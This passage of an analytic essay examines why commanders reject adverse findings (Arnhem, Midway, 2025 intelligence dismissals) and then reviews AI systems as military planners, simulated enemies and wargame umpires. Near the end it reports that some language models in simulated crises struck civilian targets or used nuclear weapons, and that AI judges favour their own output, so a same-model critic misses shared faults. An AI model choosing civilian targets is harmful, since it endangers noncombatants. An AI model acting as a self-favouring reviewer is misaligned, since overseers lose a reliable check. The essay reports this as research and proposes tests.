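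Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that American agencies did not systematically evaluate structured techniques, even though they were using them more. In their pilot review of 63 finished intelligence products, those that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes and implications, but sometimes left key assumptions unclear. The review did not check whether the products' judgments were correct. Analysts were also not randomly assigned to use the techniques, so the broader coverage may be due to better analysts using them more often.

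The researchers proposed controlled experiments under realistic conditions. Ten years later, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (2026) that analysts would judge the future better if they combined structured techniques with forecasting methods, but they do not test this.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Arithmetic improved the 50 British analysts' probabilities more than the matrix did. The researchers first made each analyst's four figures add up to 100 with the smallest possible change. If an analyst gave 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, which total 120, the researchers subtracted 5 points from each. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, and averaging those of only two or three analysts achieved most of that further reduction.

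These improvements are less impressive next to two simple alternatives. Ignoring the evidence and answering 25 per cent for every tribe would have given an average error of 13.5 points, which is better than the typical analyst after correction. Copying the tribes' shares of the population would have given an average error of 9.5 points, almost as good as 50 analysts combined. However, copying the shares would have ranked the Dengo as most likely, while averaging more analysts' estimates steadily improved the ranking of the tribes.

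Correction should carry over to a real agency more easily than devil's advocacy, because it does not require a junior analyst to contradict anyone. However, analysts would need to write down numbers, which they seldom do.

### Role-play as a forecast

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested whether people acting out a conflict can predict how it will end. Students read a description of a real but disguised dispute, played the people involved and negotiated until they reached a decision. Green counted their decision as a forecast of what the real parties had done. The disputes ranged from a nurses' pay claim to a quarrel between countries over river water.

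*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2004) compares forecasts for eight conflicts. Students who read the description and guessed were right in 32 per cent of 357 forecasts. Twenty-three game theorists, specialists in the mathematics of strategic choice, were right in 31 per cent of 102 forecasts, and the role-players in 62 per cent of 105. In related work, Green found that people who systematically compared a dispute with similar past cases were right 45 per cent of the time.

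Three of the eight conflicts were new. Green chose types that game theorists prefer, in case the earlier selection had put game theorists at a disadvantage. In *Assessing Game Theory*, a commentary on Green's earlier work, Armstrong could not find any previous study of how well game theory predicts real decisions. He thought the biases in Green's design favoured the game theorists, though he had advocated role-playing as a forecasting method.

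The main weakness is that the 105 role-plays covered only eight conflicts, so they were not independent tests. Green also prepared the material knowing how each dispute had ended. If the descriptions of two or three conflicts led players towards the real outcome, much of the advantage could disappear.

Green and Armstrong (2011) later tried a simpler method, asking people to imagine themselves in each party's position without acting anything out. The 27 naval postgraduate students who did this were right 31 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent expected from guessing. A red cell that writes an estimate of the enemy commander's next move does something similar, though it should know far more about the commander than those students knew about the disputes. A freely played wargame is closer to role-play, the method that worked.

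Of these methods, role-play has the best evidence that it would work in real planning, because Green tested it against decisions that people made with a great deal at stake. His results also lend some support to the SIGMA players of 1964, who McNamara thought had neglected rational calculation. Green's game theorists, who specialise in such calculation, predicted no better than students who guessed. However, Green's forecasters chose from a short list of outcomes, and a brigade commander has no such list of what the enemy might do.

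### What nobody has tested

No published trial appears to have compared staffs that wargamed a course of action (COA) with similar staffs that did not, although armies have taught wargaming for generations. There also appear to be no such trials of permanent devil's-advocate offices, rival teams on the Team B model, or late reviews like the one before the Abbottabad raid. Researchers have tested the pre-mortem mainly by counting the reasons for failure that people think of or measuring how far their confidence falls, neither of which shows that their plans improved.

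One obstacle to testing wargaming is the number of staffs a trial would need. If wargaming raised the share of plans that succeed in an exercise from 50 to 70 per cent, which would be a large effect, a trial would need about 93 staffs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That is far more than the number of divisions in the Army. Student staffs at a military college are easier to find, and a trial would probably need fewer of them if it counted the serious faults in each plan instead of recording only whether the plan succeeded.

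## Why commanders and agencies reject adverse findings

An adverse finding is a conclusion from a review or wargame that a plan will fail or an estimate is wrong. Commanders and agencies have rejected such findings for several reasons, and sometimes they were right to. The table compares eight cases. In one, the Liverpool convoy games, the admiral in charge adopted the findings.

| Case | Who chose the reviewers | When they reported | Who judged the result | Did it reach the person deciding? | What changed |
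|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway, 1942 | Yamamoto's staff | Three weeks before the carriers sailed | Yamamoto's chief of staff | Yes | An order to keep torpedo bombers ready, which Nagumo abandoned |
| Convoy games, 1942 | The Royal Navy | While convoys were sailing | Roberts, using reports of real attacks | Yes | A new drill for escorts |
| Arnhem, 1944 | Nobody; officers objected on their own | In the last week | Browning and Montgomery | Yes | Nothing in that week |
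| SIGMA II, 1964 | The Joint Chiefs | After officials had agreed that bombing was inevitable | The control group | McNamara, but apparently not Johnson | Nothing known |
| Team B, 1976 | Critics of earlier estimates helped | Three weeks before the official estimate | Nobody | Yes | Disputed |
| Millennium Challenge, 2002 | Joint Forces Command | During the exercise | Its own control group | Yes | The fleet came back; two of four concepts went forward |
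| Abbottabad, 2011 | The CIA or the White House | Days before the raid | Obama | Yes | The raid went ahead |
| Israel, 2023 | Military Intelligence | 10 to 16 days before the attack | The officers whose estimate it disputed | Senior officials, by the reviewer's account | Nothing known |

In most of these cases the finding reached someone who could have acted on it, so better delivery alone would not have helped much. The reviewers were also sometimes wrong. Many of Team B's claims about Soviet weapons were false, and bin Laden was in the compound despite reviewers' doubts.

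The table cannot prove what causes rejection. *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010) warns that studying only failures cannot show whether the supposed causes were also present in successes. Few historians write about commanders who umpired their own wargames, ignored the results and won, though there must have been many.

### The warning before Arnhem

In September 1944 Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery planned to land three airborne divisions near a series of Dutch bridges and send tanks up more than sixty miles of road to join them. The British 1st Airborne Division would take the farthest bridge, at Arnhem, and would have to hold out longest. Major Brian Urquhart, the 25-year-old chief intelligence officer of the British Airborne Corps, thought the plan unsound. (He was no relation of Roy Urquhart, who commanded the division.)

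Urquhart told his story in The New York Review of Books. Around 10 September he read that two SS armoured divisions were refitting near Arnhem. He asked for low-level photographs, which showed tanks parked under trees, and took them to the corps commander, Lieutenant General Frederick Browning. Browning treated him like a child having a nightmare. Later that day the corps's chief doctor ordered Urquhart to take sick leave for exhaustion, threatening him with a court martial if he refused. He handed over his job on 15 September, two days before the landing. By his figures, 2,163 of the British division's 10,005 men escaped back across the river.

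Later research contradicts much of this story. In *Arnhem*, the RAF historian Ritchie (2024) traces it to photographs that a Spitfire took from high altitude on 12 September, which were found in a Dutch university collection in 2014. The tanks in the photographs were old models, probably from a training regiment, and had left by late afternoon. Hardly any German tanks were near Arnhem when the British landed. On 7 September, Browning himself had told the division's senior officers about the SS troops. Three days later, Montgomery enlarged the operation from one airborne division to three because of such reports.

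Urquhart therefore told his superiors something they already knew, and his photographs showed the wrong tanks, but his conclusion was still more accurate than theirs. The SS divisions had lost most of their tanks but fought far better than Montgomery expected, and the Germans gathered trainees, garrison troops and stragglers around them faster than anyone on the Allied side had foreseen.

Senior officers also failed to change the plan, so Urquhart's junior rank does not fully explain why he failed. Lieutenant General Miles Dempsey, whose army would advance up the road, wanted to cross the Rhine further south, at Wesel. After the plan had grown to three divisions, Lieutenant General Walter Bedell Smith, chief of staff to the supreme commander, Dwight Eisenhower, urged Montgomery to put a second division at Arnhem, even if that meant giving up some of the American landings. Bedell Smith recalled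 that Montgomery "ridiculed the idea".

Montgomery was already committed. He wanted to beat the Americans into Germany, he had a date for the operation, and he had just strengthened the plan. A concession like this can make the next warning easier to dismiss, because the planner feels he has already allowed for the danger. Yamamoto was in a similar position before Midway. Urquhart came to think that once powerful people have made up their minds, their decision is "almost impervious to reason or argument".

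### The cost of objecting

Other officers doubted the Arnhem plan but had reasons to keep quiet. Urquhart thought Brigadier John Hackett could not criticise the plan in public because he was about to lead three thousand men into the battle. Major General Richard Gale, who commanded another division, told Browning that he would have resigned rather than carry it out. Browning asked him not to spread his doubts in case they damaged morale, according to Max Hastings, who reviewed Antony Beevor's history of the battle in The New York Review of Books.

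Major General Stanisław Sosabowski, who commanded the Polish parachute brigade, objected openly at the briefing. After the defeat Browning had him dismissed, and Montgomery complained that the Poles had fought very badly. Hastings considers this scapegoating. Whatever Browning's motive, other officers could see that Sosabowski had objected and lost his command, and that Browning was knighted.

When objecting can damage a career, a commander learns less from silence. If nobody speaks up at a briefing, he may conclude that nobody has found a fault, when several people have found one but kept quiet to protect their next posting.

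### Umpires, remedies and secrecy

A planner who controls the adjudication can change an adverse result instead of arguing with it. Ugaki did this before Midway, as did the control group in Millennium Challenge. An independent umpire might have accepted some of their technical reasons for the changes and still recorded that a carrier was lost.

Independent umpires can protect the record of a game, but they cannot make officials accept the result or act on it. General LeMay disputed the umpiring in SIGMA II, although it had been generous to his bombers.

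Some officials may reject a finding because it gives them no alternative to act on. In 1964, Robert Johnson's study group criticised the bombing strategy but had no better one to offer, whereas the Liverpool games gave Admiral Noble a drill he could order the next day.

Commanders may reject an adverse finding even when it comes with a remedy, because what they would have to give up also matters. Dempsey and Bedell Smith both offered remedies, but Dempsey's would have required Montgomery to give up the bridge he wanted, and Bedell Smith's might have required him to give up others.

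Secrecy can keep a finding from the people who need it, as it did with Hamas's invasion plan and at Arnhem. Brigadier Gerald Lathbury, whose brigade had to capture the Arnhem bridge, heard about the SS troops at a briefing for the smaller, earlier operation. He did not remember anyone mentioning them again, and told an official historian, "I certainly never considered it in my plan." Lieutenant Colonel John Frost, who led the battalion that reached the bridge, told Urquhart decades later that he had never received the information.

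Part of the problem was that strong evidence looked like rumor. The best reports came from decrypted German messages, and to protect the codebreakers, headquarters had to attribute them to prisoners and other sources when passing them to the divisions.

### Three dismissals in 2025

In a memo quoted by Common Dreams, the US National Intelligence Council judged on 7 April 2025 that Venezuela's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang Tren de Aragua. President Donald Trump had claimed that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, controlled the gang. According to a CNN report published by KION, the memo undercut the administration's main argument for using the Alien Enemies Act to speed up deportations.

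In May, about a week after the memo became public, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard fired the council's acting head, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Each had more than 25 years' experience. Her office said that they opposed Trump, according to PBS News' *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief* (2025). It also said that she fired them because she wanted to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025). It was unclear whether either official had helped write the memo.

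On 22 August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency had estimated that American air strikes on Iran in June had delayed its nuclear programme by only months. Trump called the estimate "flat out wrong" and insisted that the strikes had completely destroyed the sites.

Newser's *Hegseth Fires Top Pentagon Intelligence Official* (2025) reports that officials attributed Kruse's removal to a "loss of confidence". Saudi Gazette's *Pentagon fires intelligence chief after Iran attack assessment* (2025), published the next day, reports that the Pentagon had given no official explanation. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, accused the administration of treating intelligence as a "loyalty test" in *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner* (2025).

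The timing supports Warner's reading but does not prove it. Military Times' *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2025) reports that Hegseth also fired the chief of the Navy Reserve and the admiral in charge of Naval Special Warfare Command that day. Neither job involved estimating the damage in Iran.

Gabbard's reason would be good if it were true, because a president can learn little from analysts who contradict him regardless of the evidence. But honest analysts also contradict a president when he is wrong, so one unwelcome memo is not enough to establish bias. Gabbard would need to show that the council had repeatedly leaned against Trump in cases where later evidence supported him.

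Urquhart's removal took a doubter out of the headquarters before the battle, but the 2025 dismissals came after the findings were public and could not suppress them. They could make the next analyst more cautious, but that would be hard to detect because an estimate softened out of fear reads much like a sincere one.

Open records of accuracy would help both sides. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) point out in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that agencies are blamed for both false alarms and missed attacks. They want the two parties to agree on accuracy measures open enough to show whether anyone has politicised the estimates.

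### How much should an objection count?

Suppose 20 of every 100 plans are bad, and a commander can ask either a habitual objector or a selective one to review them. The habitual objector opposes 90 per cent of bad plans but also 80 per cent of good ones. The selective objector opposes 70 per cent of bad plans and only 10 per cent of good ones.

| Out of 100 plans | Habitual objector | Selective objector |
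|---|---|---|
| Objections to the 20 bad plans | 18 | 14 |
| Objections to the 80 good plans | 64 | 8 |
| Chance a plan is bad after an objection | 18 in 82, or 22% | 14 in 22, or 64% |
| Chance a plan is bad after no objection | 2 in 18, or 11% | 6 in 78, or 8% |

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a reviewer objects to bad plans than to good ones. It is 90/80, or about 1.1, for the habitual objector and 70/10, or 7, for the selective one. An objection multiplies the odds that a plan is bad by this ratio. If those odds start at 1 to 4, an objection from the selective reviewer raises them to 7 to 4, a probability of 64 per cent. An objection from the habitual reviewer hardly changes them, so a commander can reasonably give it little weight. The commander should pay more attention when the habitual objector doesn't object, because that halves the odds that the plan is bad.

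An inquiry after a disaster tends to favour the habitual objector over a better reviewer, because it examines only plans that failed. He warned about 90 per cent of those, and the inquiry does not consider the 64 good plans he also opposed.

What the commander should do also depends on the stakes. Suppose a delay long enough to fix a bad plan does 1 unit of harm, while launching a bad plan does 3. He should delay if the chance that the plan is bad is above one in three, so only the selective objector would change his mind. If launching a bad plan does 10 units of harm, the threshold falls to one in ten, and he should have delayed before anybody objected, when the chance was 20 per cent.

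A reviewer's track record matters most when the commander cannot check her objection himself. If she says the guns will run out of ammunition, he can count the rounds, so it doesn't matter how often she has been wrong before.

Israel's chief of staff in 1973, David Elazar, suffered from a false alarm of this kind. Israeli commanders had thought an attack more likely in May than they did in October, but no attack came that month. Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers, and he failed to persuade his colleagues when he was right. This account is second-hand, since the political scientist Richard Betts heard it from another scholar, Michael Handel.

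Suppose Elazar's colleagues had at first thought he was equally likely to be a habitual or a selective objector. A warning from him would then have raised their estimate of the danger from 20 per cent to 31 per cent. But a habitual objector is eight times as likely as a selective one to raise a false alarm, so after his false alarm in May they should have put the odds that he was a habitual objector at 8 to 1. The same warning in October would then have raised their estimate from 20 per cent to only 23 per cent.

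But they may have been wrong to count May against him, because an enemy who sees the other side mobilise may call off his attack, which makes a correct warning look false.

Routinely denying that war is coming also produces a flattering record. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher, in service from 1903 to 1950, who boasted that he had been wrong only twice in denying each year that war was coming.

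### Betts and his critics

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argues that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, leaders have little time, and reforms decay. He puts most of the blame on leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He considers some of the usual remedies impractical and argues that others, such as devil's advocacy, solve old problems but create new ones.

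One of his examples is the reforms that Israel's Agranat commission proposed after the 1973 war. The United States already had a counterpart to each of them, and it had also failed to foresee the war. This is good evidence that such offices are not sufficient, though one shared failure cannot show that they never help.

Betts also doubts that a leader can solve the problem by hearing from rival advisers on equal terms. Giving them equal resources strengthens mistaken arguments as well as correct ones, and a leader who is not an expert will struggle to choose between experts. In 2002, for example, few senators could have judged whether an aluminium tube was suitable for a centrifuge.

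Later American experience supports his point about decay. American agencies tried to set up their own devil's advocacy programme after the 1973 war, but *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* describes it as "largely unknown" by the time of the Hamas attack fifty years later.

Jervis agrees that errors will always occur but thinks analysts could make fewer of them. He wants them to state hypotheses that evidence could disprove, and to ask what they should be seeing if they are right. He studied the Iraq estimate and the CIA's failure to foresee the Iranian revolution of 1979, and concluded that better analysis would have made both judgements less certain but would not have reversed them. He also doubts that leaders want better intelligence as much as they claim, because weak intelligence leaves them free to follow their own instincts and gives them somebody to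 blame afterwards.

Joshua Rovner puts more weight on domestic politics in *Fixing the Facts* (2011), arguing that leaders are most likely to pressure intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed to a disputed policy and face strong opposition at home. In 1964 the Johnson administration could ignore the CIA's doubts that Asian countries would fall one after another. By 1967 it had told the public that it was winning in Vietnam, and it pressed the agency to accept a lower count of enemy forces. If Rovner is right, this pressure is partly predictable, and reviewers should report before a leader makes a public claim. Trump had already made such a claim in both of the 2025 disputes.

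Micah Zenko is more optimistic in *Red Team* (2015), which draws on interviews with practitioners. He thinks red teams can succeed if the boss wants one and will hear bad news and act on it, and if the organisation does not use them so often that they become a nuisance. This is sound advice for a willing commander, but much of Betts's case still holds, because the commanders who most need a red team are often the least willing to listen to one.

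An organisation can bypass an unwilling commander by giving someone else the power to act on the finding, as the Navy did with its submarine-security team. Bedell Smith could only recommend a stronger force at Arnhem. Eisenhower had the authority to order one but left the decision to Montgomery.

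## Artificial intelligence as planner, opponent and umpire

A staff that doesn't have six hours to wargame two courses of action might welcome software that can draft such plans in seconds. American forces have been testing this software for several years, and they also want to use it to play the enemy and analyse wargames. Much of it relies on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate text on request.

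Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, report that secrecy and commercial interests keep most evaluations of complete AI planning systems from the public. Published tests by armed forces and researchers mostly measure how fast the software works and how many options it produces, and few measure whether a plan would work against an enemy.

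### A planner tested in a video game

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe a planning assistant they built at the US Army's research laboratory. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a mission, a description of the terrain, a list of the units on both sides and extracts from Army doctrine. Within seconds it produced several COAs, each with a name, a short explanation and one order for every unit. A commander could choose one and ask for changes in ordinary English.

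The researchers tested the plans in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units, mostly tanks, had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The friendly side gained ten points for each unit that crossed and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost ten for each of its own units that was destroyed or retreated across a bridge. The best version of COA-GPT had an average score 3.4 per cent below a human expert's.

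This was impressive in one respect, because the expert steered his units throughout the battle while COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start. But its plans lost more friendly units than the expert or the older AI methods did. In the scoring, getting one more company across the river cancelled out the loss of another. A commander who has to decide whether a plan's likely losses are acceptable might give those losses more weight.

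The researchers also helped the software by giving every plan the same two corrections after the first draft. The first told both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation units. The second sent the scouts to one bridge and split the other ground units into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery. These corrections supplied a good part of each plan. The researchers ran five plans ten times each, but the game plays out almost the same way every time, so the fifty runs were effectively five trials.

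The biggest weakness was the game's built-in computer enemy, which put its ground units in fixed positions around the crossings and flew its one aviation unit along a set route. The brigade staff in the river example likewise assumed that the enemy reserve would stay put until daylight. Goecks and Waytowich acknowledged the problem and wanted later versions to include an enemy commander with intentions of his own.

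GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its mistakes are a poor guide to current software. The Army has kept developing COA-GPT, the system built around it. In July 2026 it took COA-GPT to Fort Irwin, California, for Project Convergence Capstone 6, which DVIDS, the US military's news service, calls the Army's largest experiment. Planners can now direct the software by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory says it could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but its announcement includes no figures on the quality of the plans.

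### How many of the options were usable?

The Air Force ran three experiments in 2025 called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). It said that in the first experiment, software made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

The second, in July, involved matching aircraft and weapons to targets, a much smaller job than planning a brigade's river crossing. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three COAs in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software produced COAs 400 times as fast.

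Claude added that some of the software's COAs would not have worked. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, is a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software assigned to a target in cloudy weather. An officer could easily miss this error, because the weapon and the target would both look right on the page. The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more favourable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people. It also says that in one case 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and that one adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent.

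The third experiment, in September, covered a wider range of problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports the Air Force's figures in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce COAs | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
| Share "viable and tactically valid" | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

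These figures are imperfect evidence that software makes far fewer mistakes than officers do. They compare the best of several competing tools (97 per cent) with people's typical performance (48 per cent). The Air Force has not explained what made a COA "viable", or whether the assessors knew which ones came from software.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, listed more reservations in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which the people tended to forget under pressure but the best software retained. The company with the best tool had also tidied the spreadsheets and translated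 the written guidance into a form its software could use, so its staff deserve some of the credit for the 97 per cent.

Claude's example in July concerned weather, which the September experiment did not fully include. The organisers added some weather by hand, for instance by closing an airfield. The high score therefore doesn't show that the tools had stopped proposing infrared weapons for use in cloud.

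The experiment is decent evidence that software can apply a long briefing more reliably than hurried people. It provides little evidence of how the plans would fare against an opponent, because the published results include no opponent who responded to them. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that producing COAs was only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force could carry out.

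Later experiments have not filled the gap. After one in May 2026, Ohlund reported faster decisions but said the data were still being analyzed (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). The most recent experiment looked at operators' workload and at how to buy software quickly (Executive Gov, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

### Thunderforge and IFPV

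Thunderforge is a Pentagon project to help the headquarters responsible for the Pacific and Europe write plans. Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft won the work in March 2025. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), it is meant to draft plans and orders and to wargame courses of action automatically, so the same system would both write a plan and test it.

The best-known claim for the project is that it reduces planning time by 36 per cent. The figure comes from Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the company's own e-book. Scale AI does not explain in the advertisement which tasks it timed or whether the faster plans were as good. A 36 per cent saving would give a brigade staff with 12 hours to plan more than four extra hours, which it could use for eight half-hour wargame turns or for other work.

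Drinkall also ran 90 simulated crises with three publicly available models, and all three chose some civilian targets. Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged about 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Google's Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9. Newer models, or ones adapted for military use, may behave differently. But the gap suggests that the model a headquarters chooses will affect what kinds of plan it gets, and its staff may not realise this.

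A Chinese university project went further than the American tests by giving its planner an opponent that reacts. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the planning among several software agents. One looks for routes, another assesses the situation, a third coordinates the units and a fourth checks the result against fixed limits. A separate program plays the enemy, predicting where the plan's most important units will go next and moving its defences and firepower to meet them.

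In the researchers' simulator, dividing up the work raised mission success by 19.4 per cent and cut costs by 41.7 per cent, compared with asking a language model for a whole plan in one step. The reacting enemy suppressed the attackers 31.8 per cent more than one that followed fixed rules.

Huang and colleagues take the last result to mean that their enemy is better at exposing weak plans. That may be right, but an enemy strong enough to beat every plan would also score well on this measure, without helping a commander tell good plans from weak ones. To show that their enemy beats bad plans more often than good ones, the researchers would need to test it on plans whose quality they had established independently. All the tests also ran in one simulator, so an error in its model of terrain or weapons would distort both the plans and the enemy's responses.

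### Software as the enemy

The US Air Force intends to use AI on both sides of its wargames. Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that the tools for developing American COAs "apply equally well on the 'red' side", according to Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*. He hopes to build simulated personalities of commanders to represent confusion in battle, which wargames handle badly. (Niewood called the technology "SI", for super intelligence, which is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

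AI players' behaviour can depend heavily on the game's setup. In crises simulated by the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne, AI players used tactical nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. League and Dawson, who cite that figure in War on the Rocks, expected something similar when they had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute. Instead, the players made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They also avoided war when League and Dawson gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

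League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. But if AI players used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of crises regardless of how the game was set up, the chance of three peaceful games in a row would be about one in 8,000. Something about the games, or perhaps the models, must have made a difference.

A few runs can't show what caused the difference in results. League and Dawson suspect the goals set for the players. But their players could also write any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a menu, and a menu that lists nuclear strikes may prompt players to consider them. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the models' training material, which contains a great deal about coercion and deterrence and much less about calming a crisis. One way to separate the first two explanations would be to run the game with and without set goals, and with and without a menu, perhaps fifty times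 for each of the four combinations. This would be very expensive with human players but fairly cheap with software.

More runs would not make the players realistic, however. War on the Rocks compares repeating a game with one model to repeatedly weighing meat with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Suppose a simulated enemy commander sends his tanks to the river in 90 per cent of games, but only 40 per cent of real commanders would. After a thousand games, the staff's estimate would be 90 per cent, give or take two points, which would still be 50 points too high.

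### Software as the umpire

An umpire's rulings also depend on the rules the umpire works under, and software makes this unusually easy to measure. In *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, Epstein (2026) took 378 actions from nine games in which the players followed a script. For each action, an umpire set a target number and a roll of a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only the umpire, so any difference in the results came from the rulings.

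Under rigid adjudication, a rulebook set the target number. Under semi-rigid adjudication, an AI model could adjust that number, and under free adjudication the model set it. Epstein used two models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had each judge the same actions twice.

When a model judged the same actions again, it changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes under semi-rigid adjudication and 14 to 16 per cent under free adjudication. As expected, the models were more consistent with a rulebook. Switching to the other model changed only about three percentage points more of the outcomes than having the same model judge again, a difference too small to confirm with nine games.

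Suppose the outcome of a wargame depends on 12 rulings, and each has a 15 per cent chance of changing if the umpire judges it again. The chance that at least one would change is 86 per cent. At 5 per cent per ruling, it falls to 46 per cent. A staff that plays its river crossing once with a free umpire might therefore see one of several results the same umpire could have produced from the same dice rolls.

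Totals can hide these changes. Epstein also tried a panel of four AI judges, which reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. The number of successful actions changed by only eight, because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. The amount of disagreement within the panel did not predict which rulings were fragile. One of the exercise's published conclusions rested on just 15 rulings, and how often that conclusion appeared changed every time a model judged the actions again.

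The test could not show which rulings were correct, because there was no right answer to compare them with. It also did not include human umpires, who may be no more consistent. The scenario was a policy dispute over an AI accident, so the percentages may be different for a battle. Still, a staff can easily have a software umpire repeat its rulings before relying on them, which is harder with a human umpire, who will remember his first decision.

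The Air Force has started with the less contentious job of keeping records. *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (Jamison, 2026) describes a two-week wargame held in March 2026 with more than 150 participants. The WarMatrix system recorded important decisions and the evidence behind them, and used AI to speed up the analysis. A record like this could have preserved the original ship losses in Millennium Challenge if the organisers had let outsiders read it.

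### Three hundred plans and one staff

Software that drafts plans may produce far more options than reviewers can examine. In the second DASH experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need about five hours to read the options for a single problem.

Wargaming them all would be impractical. At the brigade staff's rate of six half-hour plays for each COA, 300 COAs would take 1,800 plays, or 900 hours. Software will therefore have to shorten the list before anyone sees it, and the criteria it uses to rank the options will matter more than the review that follows.

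Choosing from a longer list should usually produce a better plan, but the winner's score will also overstate its quality by more, so a commander who believes the score will be more disappointed. Suppose that plan quality follows a bell curve and that the errors in a simulator's scores are as large as the real differences between plans. The top-scoring plan out of three will on average be 0.6 standard deviations of plan quality better than a typical plan, but look 1.2 better. The top-scoring plan out of 300 will on average be about 2 better and look about 4 better.

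An error that affects many plans in the same way is more dangerous. Suppose the simulator wrongly treats a muddy forest track as a good road. Every plan that sends tanks down the track will look faster than it is. Perhaps none of three plans would use the track, but dozens of 300 may, and they will fill the top of the ranking. A staff could then spend all its time comparing plans that would fail for the same reason.

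The argument for this danger is statistical, and no published test has measured how often it occurs with military plans. The DASH reports also give no count of how many options were really different. The Army requires COAs to be distinguishable, so three hundred versions of one plan would not meet its standard.

### A critic that makes the same mistakes

A staff could ask a second AI to criticise the first one's plan. Suppose that 20 of every 100 plans contain a serious fault and that the critic never raises a false alarm. If it catches four faults in five, 4 bad plans get through, and a plan that passes has about a 5 per cent chance of being bad. But a critic that runs on the same model as the planner may share the false assumption that caused the fault. If it therefore catches only one fault in five, 16 bad plans get through, and a plan that passes has about a 17 per cent chance of being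 bad, little better than the 20 per cent before the review.

Some evidence from outside military planning suggests that this is a real problem. Epstein cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that AI judges favour their own writing, and that those better at recognising it show a stronger bias. Another 2024 study, by Verga and colleagues, found that a panel of models from different developers was less biased than one large model and agreed more closely with people.

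Using another company's model may therefore help, but how much probably depends on the question. Llama chose nearly four times as many civilian targets as Gemini in Drinkall's simulations, so using one to review the other's plans might well have produced objections. Epstein's two umpires, however, differed from each other only slightly more than each differed from itself across repeated runs. No published trial appears to have tested whether a second model finds the faults in a first model's military plan.

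A test of whether a model finds faults in its own plans as well as it does in a rival model's would be fairly easy to run. The Army built COA-GPT so that researchers can replace its components, and the Air Force owns software that lets competing companies' tools run side by side. Researchers could plant known faults in plans from two models and count how many each model finds in both sets. They should also include some sound plans, to count false alarms.

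Even a very different model will miss some faults in a plan if it works from the same information as the planner. If the ground across the river is wrongly listed as firm in the briefing pack, both the planner and the critic will probably accept it, so someone still has to send a patrol to check. Obama's advisers were in a similar position, because they all relied on the same intelligence about Abbottabad.

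A simpler program can also catch mistakes that a language model misses. A program that adds up shells, fuel and lorry loads would find the artillery's shortage in the river example every time. Because it only does arithmetic, it would not share the planner's opinions, but it also would not detect that the enemy might attack at midnight.

### An enemy who suits the plan

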